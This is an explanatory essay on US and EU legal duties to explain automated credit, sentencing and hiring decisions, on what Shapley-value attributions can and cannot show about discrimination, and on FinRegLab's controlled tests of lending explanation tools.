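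## What the duty to give reasons asks of an explanation

Discrimination claims depend on comparisons between groups, which a refused applicant rarely sees. US credit law also entitles anyone against whom a creditor takes adverse action to a statement of the specific reasons (ECOA, *Title 15 § 1691* of the U.S. Code). In *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, lending practitioners expect explanations of individual scores to be a primary way for lenders that use machine learning to produce these statements.

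### Specific and principal reasons

Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing a higher credit limit. A creditor normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can put the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days.

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the action. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. Under the official comments published with the rule in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The comments set no fixed number of reasons but describe more than four as unlikely to help. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if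 the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the comments give "age of automobile" as an example.

A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can lawfully list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short, so the applicant may not learn whether a longer or shorter period would help.

Courts and Congress meant the notice to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct mistakes in their records or improve their credit. The notice is better at helping applicants than at discouraging discrimination. One applicant's notice contains nothing about how the lender treated anyone else, and a proxy for race can appear on it as an ordinary fact about where the applicant lives.

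### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The agency concluded that under ECOA and Regulation B, lenders may not use such a model if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. An endnote covers post-hoc explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, which analysts apply to a finished model. The agency wrote that these methods only approximate the model, so creditors must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

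The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders who use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms against ticking one that was merely close to the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought profession mattered because of its link to future earnings. A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought, because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

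The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), as part of a withdrawal of 67 guidance documents (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). NCLC (2025) reads it as a pause while the agency reviews each document, because the agency criticised guidance in general in its notice but no specific interpretation. However, the agency said it would not prioritise enforcing the guidance in the meantime.

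The statute, the regulation and the official comments remain in force. The agency had issued the circulars as policy statements, which imposed no legal requirements on lenders. In August 2025, Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* still listed specific reasons among the required contents of a notice. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not remove the duty to give reasons either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to adverse action notices.

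Much of the circulars' guidance is also in the comments. For instance, the bar on ticking the closest listed reason comes from the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The main loss is the endnote on validation, which has no equivalent in the comments. But a lender still has to describe the factors it actually scored, and it will struggle to show that it has done so if it has never compared its attributions with its model's behaviour.

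### From attributions to a notice

Before explaining a score, the lender has to establish that the score caused the refusal. Many lenders combine a model with fixed rules and human review. If an applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a rule automatically excludes anyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. In both cases, attributions for the model's score would not explain the refusal. Similarly, when a lender buys a score from a credit bureau, listing the main factors behind that score does not satisfy the lender's duty to explain its own decision.

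The lender then chooses a reference point. Take a score based on credit utilisation, *U*, the percentage of available credit that a borrower is using, and length of credit history in years, *H*:

$$\text{score}=600-U+5H$$

In one example, a lender's pass mark is 590. An applicant with 70 per cent credit utilisation and 4 years of credit history scores 550, 40 points short. The lender could compare this applicant with people who only just pass, who average 60 per cent utilisation and 10 years of history, or with all applicants, who average 20 per cent and 11 years.

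| Reference point | Average score | Utilisation's share | History's share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just passed: 60%, 10 years | 590 | −10 | −30 | Length of history |
| All applicants: 20%, 11 years | 635 | −50 | −35 | Utilisation |

Both rows cover the same model, applicant and decision, but they compare the applicant with different groups. Using 70 per cent of available credit stands out a great deal among all applicants but hardly at all among people near the pass mark, who also tend to use much of theirs.

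Because the two inputs do not interact, each one's Shapley value is simply the applicant's points for it minus the reference group's average points:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\overline{f_i}$$

Regulation B's official commentary describes the same calculation, though it dates from the era of points-based scorecards and does not mention Shapley values. It suggests finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average score for that factor. In a model with interactions, an input has no separate score to compare with an average. SHAP assigns it one. This is a reasonable extension of the official method, but the commentary does not specifically endorse it.

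The lender must average the reference group's points. If it instead scores an imaginary customer with average characteristics, it can get a different answer. Suppose the lender gives 5 points for each year of history, up to 10 years, and half the reference group has 2 years while the other half has 20. Half get 10 points and half get 50, so the average is 30, and an applicant with 4 years, who gets 20, is 10 points behind. An imaginary customer with the average history of 11 years would get the full 50, so the same applicant would appear to be 30 points behind.

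Large models often include several versions of the same fact, and an explanation divides that fact's effect among them. If three measures of utilisation lower an applicant's score by 12, 11 and 9 points and history lowers it by 20, history leads the list when the measures are counted separately, but utilisation leads with 32 when they are combined. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* recommends grouping strongly correlated inputs, partly because this can reconcile the two ways of handling them in a Shapley calculation.

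The law limits grouping, however. A creditor that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors must disclose them separately where they apply. Grouping can also hide a reason. If one input lowers an applicant's score by 25 points and another in the same group raises it by 20, the group shows a net loss of only 5 points and may not be listed, although the first input could be a principal reason that the lender is not allowed to omit. An auditor should therefore see the attributions before and after grouping.

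Next the lender ranks the groups that lowered the score and selects those that lowered it most, usually up to four. With 30 inputs, the choice of reference point can determine which reasons the applicant receives, but it would do little harm with only two, since the lender would probably list both. Order matters more under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit reports and background checks. A lender that has used a credit score from such a report must disclose the key factors behind that score, which the statute defines as listed in order of importance.

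Finally, the lender turns each entry into words, usually with a fixed table that matches inputs to phrases. Even a careful attribution can lead to a false notice if the table matches "number of finance-company loans" to "insufficient credit references". The sample forms let lenders add their own reasons or tick "other" and explain, so the limits of the checklist do not justify a false notice.

The same review also warns that retraining a model on new data, or changing its configuration, can alter the explanation for an applicant even when nothing about that applicant has changed. It suggests testing explanations for stability and pairing them with constrained models, such as those in which a higher income can never lower the score. Controlled tests, including those by the research group FinRegLab, can measure how well particular tools identify the right inputs.

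### Which reference point the law accepts

US law accepts both reference points in the table. The comments expressly allow a lender to compare an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. They also allow any method whose results are "substantially similar" to either, without defining how similar. The text did not change in 2026, since a later copy, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the same passage. One sample letter lists reasons why an applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants", which fits a comparison with all applicants more naturally, but the samples are only illustrative.

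There is a good argument for comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. The applicant was refused the loan for being 40 points short, and the shares in the first row add up to exactly 40. Those in the second row add up to 85, including 45 points that the applicant did not need. But a comparison with people who only just passed plays down any weakness that most of them also have. Here it reduces the share for utilisation, the input the applicant could change most easily, to almost nothing.

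The permission does not cover every reference point that explanation software offers. Analysts often use the model's training data, which in lending consists largely of people who received loans, because only they have a repayment record with the lender. These borrowers are usually more creditworthy than applicants as a whole, and many of them passed comfortably, so they match neither of the two populations in the comments. A lender that uses them as the reference point would have to check that the reasons are much the same as those that either population would give.

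The law lets the lender choose the reference point, so the lender should choose it before seeing the reasons and apply it to everyone. A lender that picks it case by case can keep an awkward factor off the notice without changing the model. An auditor with the model and the applications can run both permitted methods on the same refusals and count how many notices would name different reasons.

### Reasons and advice

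The applicant who scored 550 could pass by cutting credit utilisation from 70 to 30 per cent. With utilisation unchanged, the applicant would need another eight years of credit history to pass. A notice based on a comparison with people who just passed would list length of history first, which is accurate but of little practical use. Matching that group's 10 years of history would raise the applicant's score to 580, still short of the pass mark.

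A counterfactual explanation is useful for advice but is a risky substitute for the notice. "With utilisation of 30 per cent you would have been approved" leaves out history, which lowered the applicant's score by three times as many points as utilisation did, compared with people who just passed. A lender that searches only for changes applicants can make will systematically omit factors they cannot alter, some of which may be the ones most worth challenging as unfair. It may also omit a factor whose recorded value is wrong, which defeats one purpose of the notice.

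*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* says customers should learn both what caused a refusal, such as the length of their credit history, and what steps are within their control, such as lowering their credit utilisation. A lender could do this by sending the principal reasons with a separately labelled suggestion. Regulation B does not require the suggestion, and the lender should not present it as a promise of approval, since its model or the applicant's other circumstances may change before the next application.

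### Explanation rights in the EU

EU law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It also generally requires safeguards, such as the chance to obtain human review. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

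In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person refused by a lender had asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Credit agencies had long argued that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender, which did owe one, would not have the information. The ruling leaves room for dispute about scores that a loan officer weighs against other evidence. The US notice duty has no such threshold and applies equally to decisions made entirely by people.

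*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An example would be "Utilisation of 30 per cent would have brought approval". Simply giving "credit utilisation" as the reason can satisfy Regulation B, but would probably not meet the Court's standard.

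The company had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court required it to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is involved. An auditor working for the authority may therefore see more of a model than the customer does.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right when an organisation, such as an employer or bank, uses a high-risk system in making a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a recruiter reads a ranking and then chooses. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

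Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has deferred the act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it depends on that chapter to determine which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has a stronger legal basis under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

### Secret scores at sentencing

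A defendant facing prison can have less right to an explanation than someone refused a credit card. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The company that made COMPAS treated its calculation as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the tool relied on data about groups and took sex into account.

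The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Earlier cases had condemned sentences based on information withheld from the defendant, but here the judge had seen no more of the calculation than Loomis had. The court also accepted that including sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on that factor.

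Checking the inputs would reveal a wrongly recorded arrest, but not how many points that arrest added or how much of the score came from age. The parties in *Loomis* disagreed about whether COMPAS treated sex as a risk factor or used it only to compare men with other men. Access to the model, or enough queries to it, could have settled that disagreement.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn that the calculation is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. These warnings give a judge reason for caution but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson,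 who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined to review *Loomis* in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Hiring scores as consumer reports

US employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers that use consumer reports, which are reports from agencies that collect or evaluate information about people. An employer must get the applicant's permission for such a report and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

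*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an AI-generated hiring score is a consumer report under FCRA. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the class action in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold rates applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and the plaintiffs say it does so without the disclosures, permissions and dispute procedures that FCRA requires, according to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they also allege the company uses data scraped from social media and other online sources and gives applicants no chance to correct errors. The plaintiffs do not have to prove any difference between groups. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the statute in 1970, long before hiring algorithms.

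Eightfold replies that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. It also argues that FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers themselves provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Whether FCRA applies may therefore depend largely on where the data came from. A program that scores only the résumé an applicant submitted looks like an employer's own tool, while a company that adds outside data and sells the resulting profile looks more like a background-check firm. The CFPB issued a circular on algorithmic hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew it along with the circulars on credit.

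By late April 2026 the case was in federal court in the Northern District of California. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives the docket number. The court had not yet ruled on Eightfold's motion to dismiss, which MLex reported on 20 April, but it may have done so since.

If the plaintiffs won, applicants would still get less information than a credit notice provides. They could see the report and dispute an incorrect job title or a social media profile belonging to someone else. But FCRA's duty to disclose key factors applies to credit scores, so an applicant rated 2 out of 5 might correct every error in the file and still not know which accurate information had lowered the rating.

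## What theory says an explanation can prove about discrimination

### Why an audit has to justify its measure

When base rates differ, a recidivism score with the same positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) in both. Counting people shows where the formula behind this conflict comes from. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *b* reoffend. The score labels (1 − FNR)*bN* of these reoffenders high risk, and every correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − *b*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

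$$\text{FPR}=\frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,bN\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}}{(1-b)N}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. If half of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, the score correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.43. If 30 per cent of the 1,000 people in the other group reoffend, it correctly flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 0.19.

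Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain the error rates of COMPAS among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS's high-risk labels were about equally reliable for the two groups at every threshold from 4 upwards, so the unequal error rates that ProPublica's journalists had reported were unavoidable at those thresholds. Chouldechova also calculated the effect on sentences. If a court gives high-risk defendants 18 months and everyone else 6, the average sentences of people who would not have reoffended will differ between the two groups by 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. For the invented groups above, the difference is about three months.

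Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a label. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. A score can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two situations. The proof applies whether an algorithm or a panel of human judges produces the scores.

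A developer can still equalise both error rates if they accept unequal predictive values. Better prediction also reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9, the two false positive rates in the example fall to 0.07 and 0.03.

Auditors therefore have to justify their choice of measure. False positive rates are relevant when the complaint is that people were jailed who would not have reoffended, while a judge who needs a score of 7 to mean the same for every defendant needs calibration. The base rate in the formula is also usually a rate of recorded arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates that makes the measures conflict comes from policing.

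### Splitting a gap between groups

Once an auditor has chosen a measure, feature attribution can divide the gap between groups among the inputs. This is simplest for a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An input's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between the person's value and the reference average, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* If the auditor averages these Shapley values within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's, the reference average cancels, so each input's part of the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' average values for that input.

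Take a lender whose score starts at 500, adds 2 points per thousand dollars of income and 5 per year in the current job, and subtracts 30 per late payment:

| Input | Group A average | Group B average | Weight | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 50 | 60 | 2 | −20 |
| Years in job | 4 | 7 | 5 | −15 |
| Late payments | 1.0 | 1.2 | −30 | +6 |
| Average score | 590 | 619 | | −29 |

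SHAP splits the gap between two groups' average scores into parts that add up exactly, but an impact ratio compares approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 600, while half of group B score 500 and half score 700. The averages are equal, yet a threshold of 650 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Conversely, large parts with opposite signs can cancel out and leave no gap. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) concludes that splitting the average gap with SHAP is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove equal outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the criticism and proposes testing whether the attributions are distributed differently in the two groups.

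An auditor can instead apply the Shapley formula to the approve-or-refuse decision, so that the parts add up to the gap in approval rates. But a decision with a threshold is not linear, so the parts depend on the reference point.

### Why a zero for race does not clear a model

Suppose loan officers used to take 20 points off every group A applicant's rating, and a lender trains a model on those ratings. Groups A and B are equal in size, and 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B live in the same district. If group membership is an input, the model learns the 20-point penalty, which appears in the attributions.

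Now the lender deletes group membership and retrains the model. The best-fitting model deducts 18 points inside the district and 2 outside, because those are the average penalties in the two places. Group A loses 16.4 points on average and group B loses 3.6. The attribution to race is zero, but a gap of 12.8 points remains, all of it attributed to district. Adding more proxies would bring the gap closer to 20. The model also now penalises group B applicants who live in the district, whom the loan officers had not penalised.

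The census model in which marital status and family relationship took over the role of sex followed the same pattern. Begley and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of independence. Retraining made the model's output functionally independent of sex, meaning that changing the entry for sex no longer changed the output. But equal selection rates require statistical independence, meaning that the output carries no information about sex.

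An attribution can also assign a gap to a proxy when the error is elsewhere in the data. In the SHAP tutorial's simulated loans, under-recording women's defaults creates no gap in scores at first, because none of the inputs is noticeably correlated with sex. When the programmer adds a "brand X purchase score" that is correlated with sex, a gap appears and the attribution assigns it to that input, even though the purchase data are accurate and the error is in the default records.

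### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values come in two versions, depending on how the analyst fills in missing inputs: interventional ones use the whole reference population, and conditional ones use only people who share the known inputs. Continue with the model that deducts 18 points in the district and 2 elsewhere, for an average deduction of 10. A resident of the district is 8 points below average, and the two versions explain those 8 points differently if the auditor includes race in the explanation:

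| Resident of the district | Interventional: district | Interventional: race | Conditional: district | Conditional: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −8 | 0 | −4.8 | −3.2 |
| Group B | −8 | 0 | −11.2 | +3.2 |

The conditional version assigns points to race even though the model never uses it. Most of group A live in the district, so learning only that someone belongs to group A raises the expected deduction from 10 to 16.4, which lowers the expected score by 6.4. Learning their race when the district is already known changes nothing. Race is assigned the average of −6.4 and 0, which is −3.2. Two neighbours of different races therefore get different explanations, even though the model treats them identically.

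*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme example of this effect, in which two inputs are always equal and the model reads only the first. Conditional values split the credit equally between them. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, because someone who wants to know what an algorithm does is asking what would happen if someone changed its inputs. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, and conditional values still gave it credit because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. A medical researcher looking for causes of disease may want that, since the pattern in the data matters more for that purpose than the particular model.

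For loans, Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version. They ranked each borrower's inputs by each method, then reset the inputs to average values in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That version also suits an adverse action notice, which must list factors the lender actually scored. Conditional values can help search for hidden proxies, but Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary correlations can reveal proxies too.

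Both versions have a technical drawback, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The conditional version requires a second model of how the inputs relate to each other, and errors in that model will carry over into the explanation. The interventional version scores combinations of inputs unlike anything in the data, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports Shapley values name the version used. An auditor cannot interpret a non-zero figure for race without knowing which version produced it.

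### What the impossibility results cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an attribution reveals how a model behaves near one person, for instance whether a higher income would raise that person's score. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference average, and in a model without interactions each input's attribution must depend on that input alone. The theorem covers SHAP, which has both properties, but not LIME.

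The theorem also assumes that the input can take many values, that some of the reference population lie outside the range of interest, and that the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Someone who sees only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether more income would help, or whether income matters at all.

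For example, if a score depends on income alone, the attribution to income is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores exactly the average therefore gets an attribution of zero, no matter how steeply the score rises with income at that point.

To see whether their worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. On nearly all the datasets, SHAP's accuracy was close to chance, both for whether the input mattered and for the direction of its effect. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

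An auditor can still learn several things about a model despite the theorem. In a linear score, an auditor can recover a weight by dividing the attribution by the person's distance from the average, unless that distance is zero. The slope of the model at a point correctly describes very small changes. The sum over all inputs still equals the gap between groups. An auditor with query access can also skip attribution, change the input and read the new score. For models whose output changes gradually, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change to one of ten inputs moves the output by over 1 per cent. Testing a yes-or-no input such as sex takes two queries per applicant.

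*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, showing that attribution can fail even for very simple models when inputs are correlated. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs, which supports reporting income, savings and home value together when they are correlated.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether outsiders can check that a company's explanations are genuine. Their auditor sees only a random sample of people, with a yes-or-no decision and an explanation for each. An explanation is a region around the person and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there, such as "applicants with similar incomes and more than three late payments are refused". To check the rule, the auditor needs other people from the sample who fall inside the region. In the worst case, the required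 sample grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region holds one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs a sample of tens of thousands or more.

With many inputs, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg gave an example with *d* inputs where a straight-line rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 30 inputs, that limit is about one person in 69 trillion. In such a case, rejected applicants could not expose a fabricated explanation by pooling the ones they received.

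The result does not apply to SHAP, which does not specify a region, or to auditors who can examine the model. Explanations that cover large regions can still be checked, and such explanations are realistic for tables with few inputs, according to the paper. An adverse action notice gives outsiders even less to test, because it lists factors without stating where any rule holds. Both impossibility results are therefore reasons to give auditors access to the model rather than give the public more explanations.

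### Attribution, cause and justification

Even with full access to a model and a correct attribution, an auditor learns only how the model turned inputs into scores. Janzing and colleagues state that their causal reading of Shapley values applies to the model's inputs and output, not to the relations between income, work and race in the world.

Those relations can greatly change how much of a gap each input explains. In the table of three inputs, income contributed −20 points and years in the job −15. Suppose each extra year in a job raises pay by 2,000 dollars. Group A's three fewer years then explain 6,000 dollars of its 10,000-dollar shortfall in average income, or 12 of the 20 points. Counting that indirect effect, years in the job account for −27 points and income for −8, although the model, the data and the gap are unchanged. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how to separate direct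 from indirect effects, but the analyst has to supply the causal relations, such as the 2,000 dollars a year. Popoola and Sheppard argue that, without such assumptions, no method that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that a decision process is fair.

How much an input contributes to a gap does not establish whether its use is justified. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives the examples of a coding test for software engineers and a lifting test for firefighters. Either test could account for an employer's entire gap and still be lawful if the job requires the skill, while an input that contributes two points may be unlawful if it is unrelated to the work.

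Begley and colleagues come closer to the legal question by calculating two sets of Shapley values, one for the model's accuracy and one for the gap between groups. In their census model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input, and it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. An employer could cite the contribution to accuracy to defend using marital status. But accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

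### Equally accurate models

Developers can usually train many models that perform equally well on the same data by changing the random seed, the settings or the choice of inputs. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and often call the set of such models a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models can differ in how they treat protected groups and whether they use protected inputs. In the invented example below, each group has 500 applicants, of whom 300 would repay.

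| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved: would repay / would default | 220 / 20 | 240 / 40 |
| Group B approved: would repay / would default | 280 / 80 | 260 / 60 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 48% and 72% | 56% and 64% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Total loans / defaults | 600 / 100 | 600 / 100 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The last two rows alone give a lender no reason to prefer either model, but only the second model passes the four-fifths rule.

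Explanations vary across such models too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank as the main factor about half the time when the lender retrains the model with a new random seed. They found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

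Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This is true of audits that name a single proxy. But when two interchangeable proxies swap attributions between training runs, their combined contribution can stay much the same, so an audit that reports them as a group is more reliable. Caraker and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. That average describes the training procedure, so it does not suit an applicant's notice, which has to describe the one model that made the decision.

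Multiplicity also lets a dishonest company choose a model whose explanations hide discrimination. Rawal and colleagues describe how a company can replace a discriminatory model with one that makes the same decisions about real applicants but doesn't discriminate on the unrealistic combinations of features that explanation software generates. The attributions then show no sign of discrimination, though the disparity is unchanged.

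Multiplicity mostly helps plaintiffs and careful lenders, because it makes a less discriminatory alternative more likely to exist. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally defines such an alternative as an algorithm that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. Model 2 qualifies, since both models make 100 errors in each group. The definition excludes a model that loses even a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for one group, however much it narrows the gap. The paper also provides a statistical test that starts from the assumption that no alternative exists. Failing to reject that assumption on a small sample is weak evidence that it is true.

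Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models, since they are better placed to do so than the people their models reject. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine how far such a search can go. Comparing models on past data alone can mislead. Once a lender knows who repaid, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly those people, and nearly every real model then appears to have a better alternative. Candidate models therefore need testing on applicants whom the developer did not use in the search. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition is inadequate and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on searching efficiently, but consider these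 limits weak, so they give a company little excuse for not searching.

Lenders face another obstacle, because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. A candidate model that approves people the current model refuses may be just as accurate, but the lender cannot confirm this from its own records. It would have to approve some of those applicants as an experiment, get their repayment records from other lenders, or make assumptions about whether they would have repaid.

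## Controlled tests of explanation tools

The impossibility theorems show that explanations can fail for some models, but experiments are needed to measure how often they fail on ordinary models. The investigator needs access to the model as well as the explanation, so that they can test the explanation by changing the inputs the tool identified or by looking up the model's decisions about similar people.

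FinRegLab, a US non-profit research group, ran such a test with researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) compared seven companies' tools with free software, including SHAP and LIME. They knew of no other independent public test of commercial tools against US lending rules. The report first appeared in April 2022 and was updated in July 2023, so the companies' products may have changed considerably since. It does not show which company produced which result, so a lender cannot use it to choose a supplier.

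### Models, data and criteria

The team used credit bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predicted whether a person would seriously default on a card or go bankrupt within two years. In the test data, about 15 per cent of those with a known outcome did. The records did not include race, so the team estimated it from names and addresses. It then compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones.

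Two of the team's four models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs each. The other two, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, used 652 each. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, while XGBoost adds up the results of many decision trees. The larger models were more accurate. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost rated the defaulter as riskier 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the logistic regression. This measure is called AUC. Four companies also supplied their own models.

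Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on three criteria. Fidelity is whether the inputs a tool identifies relate to the model's output. Consistency is whether different tools identify the same inputs. Usability is whether the information helps an applicant get approved or a lender reduce a disparity. The team had access to the models but had no list of correct explanations, because many of the 652 inputs overlap. They therefore compared the inputs selected by each tool with inputs picked at random and with the inputs most closely correlated with those selected.

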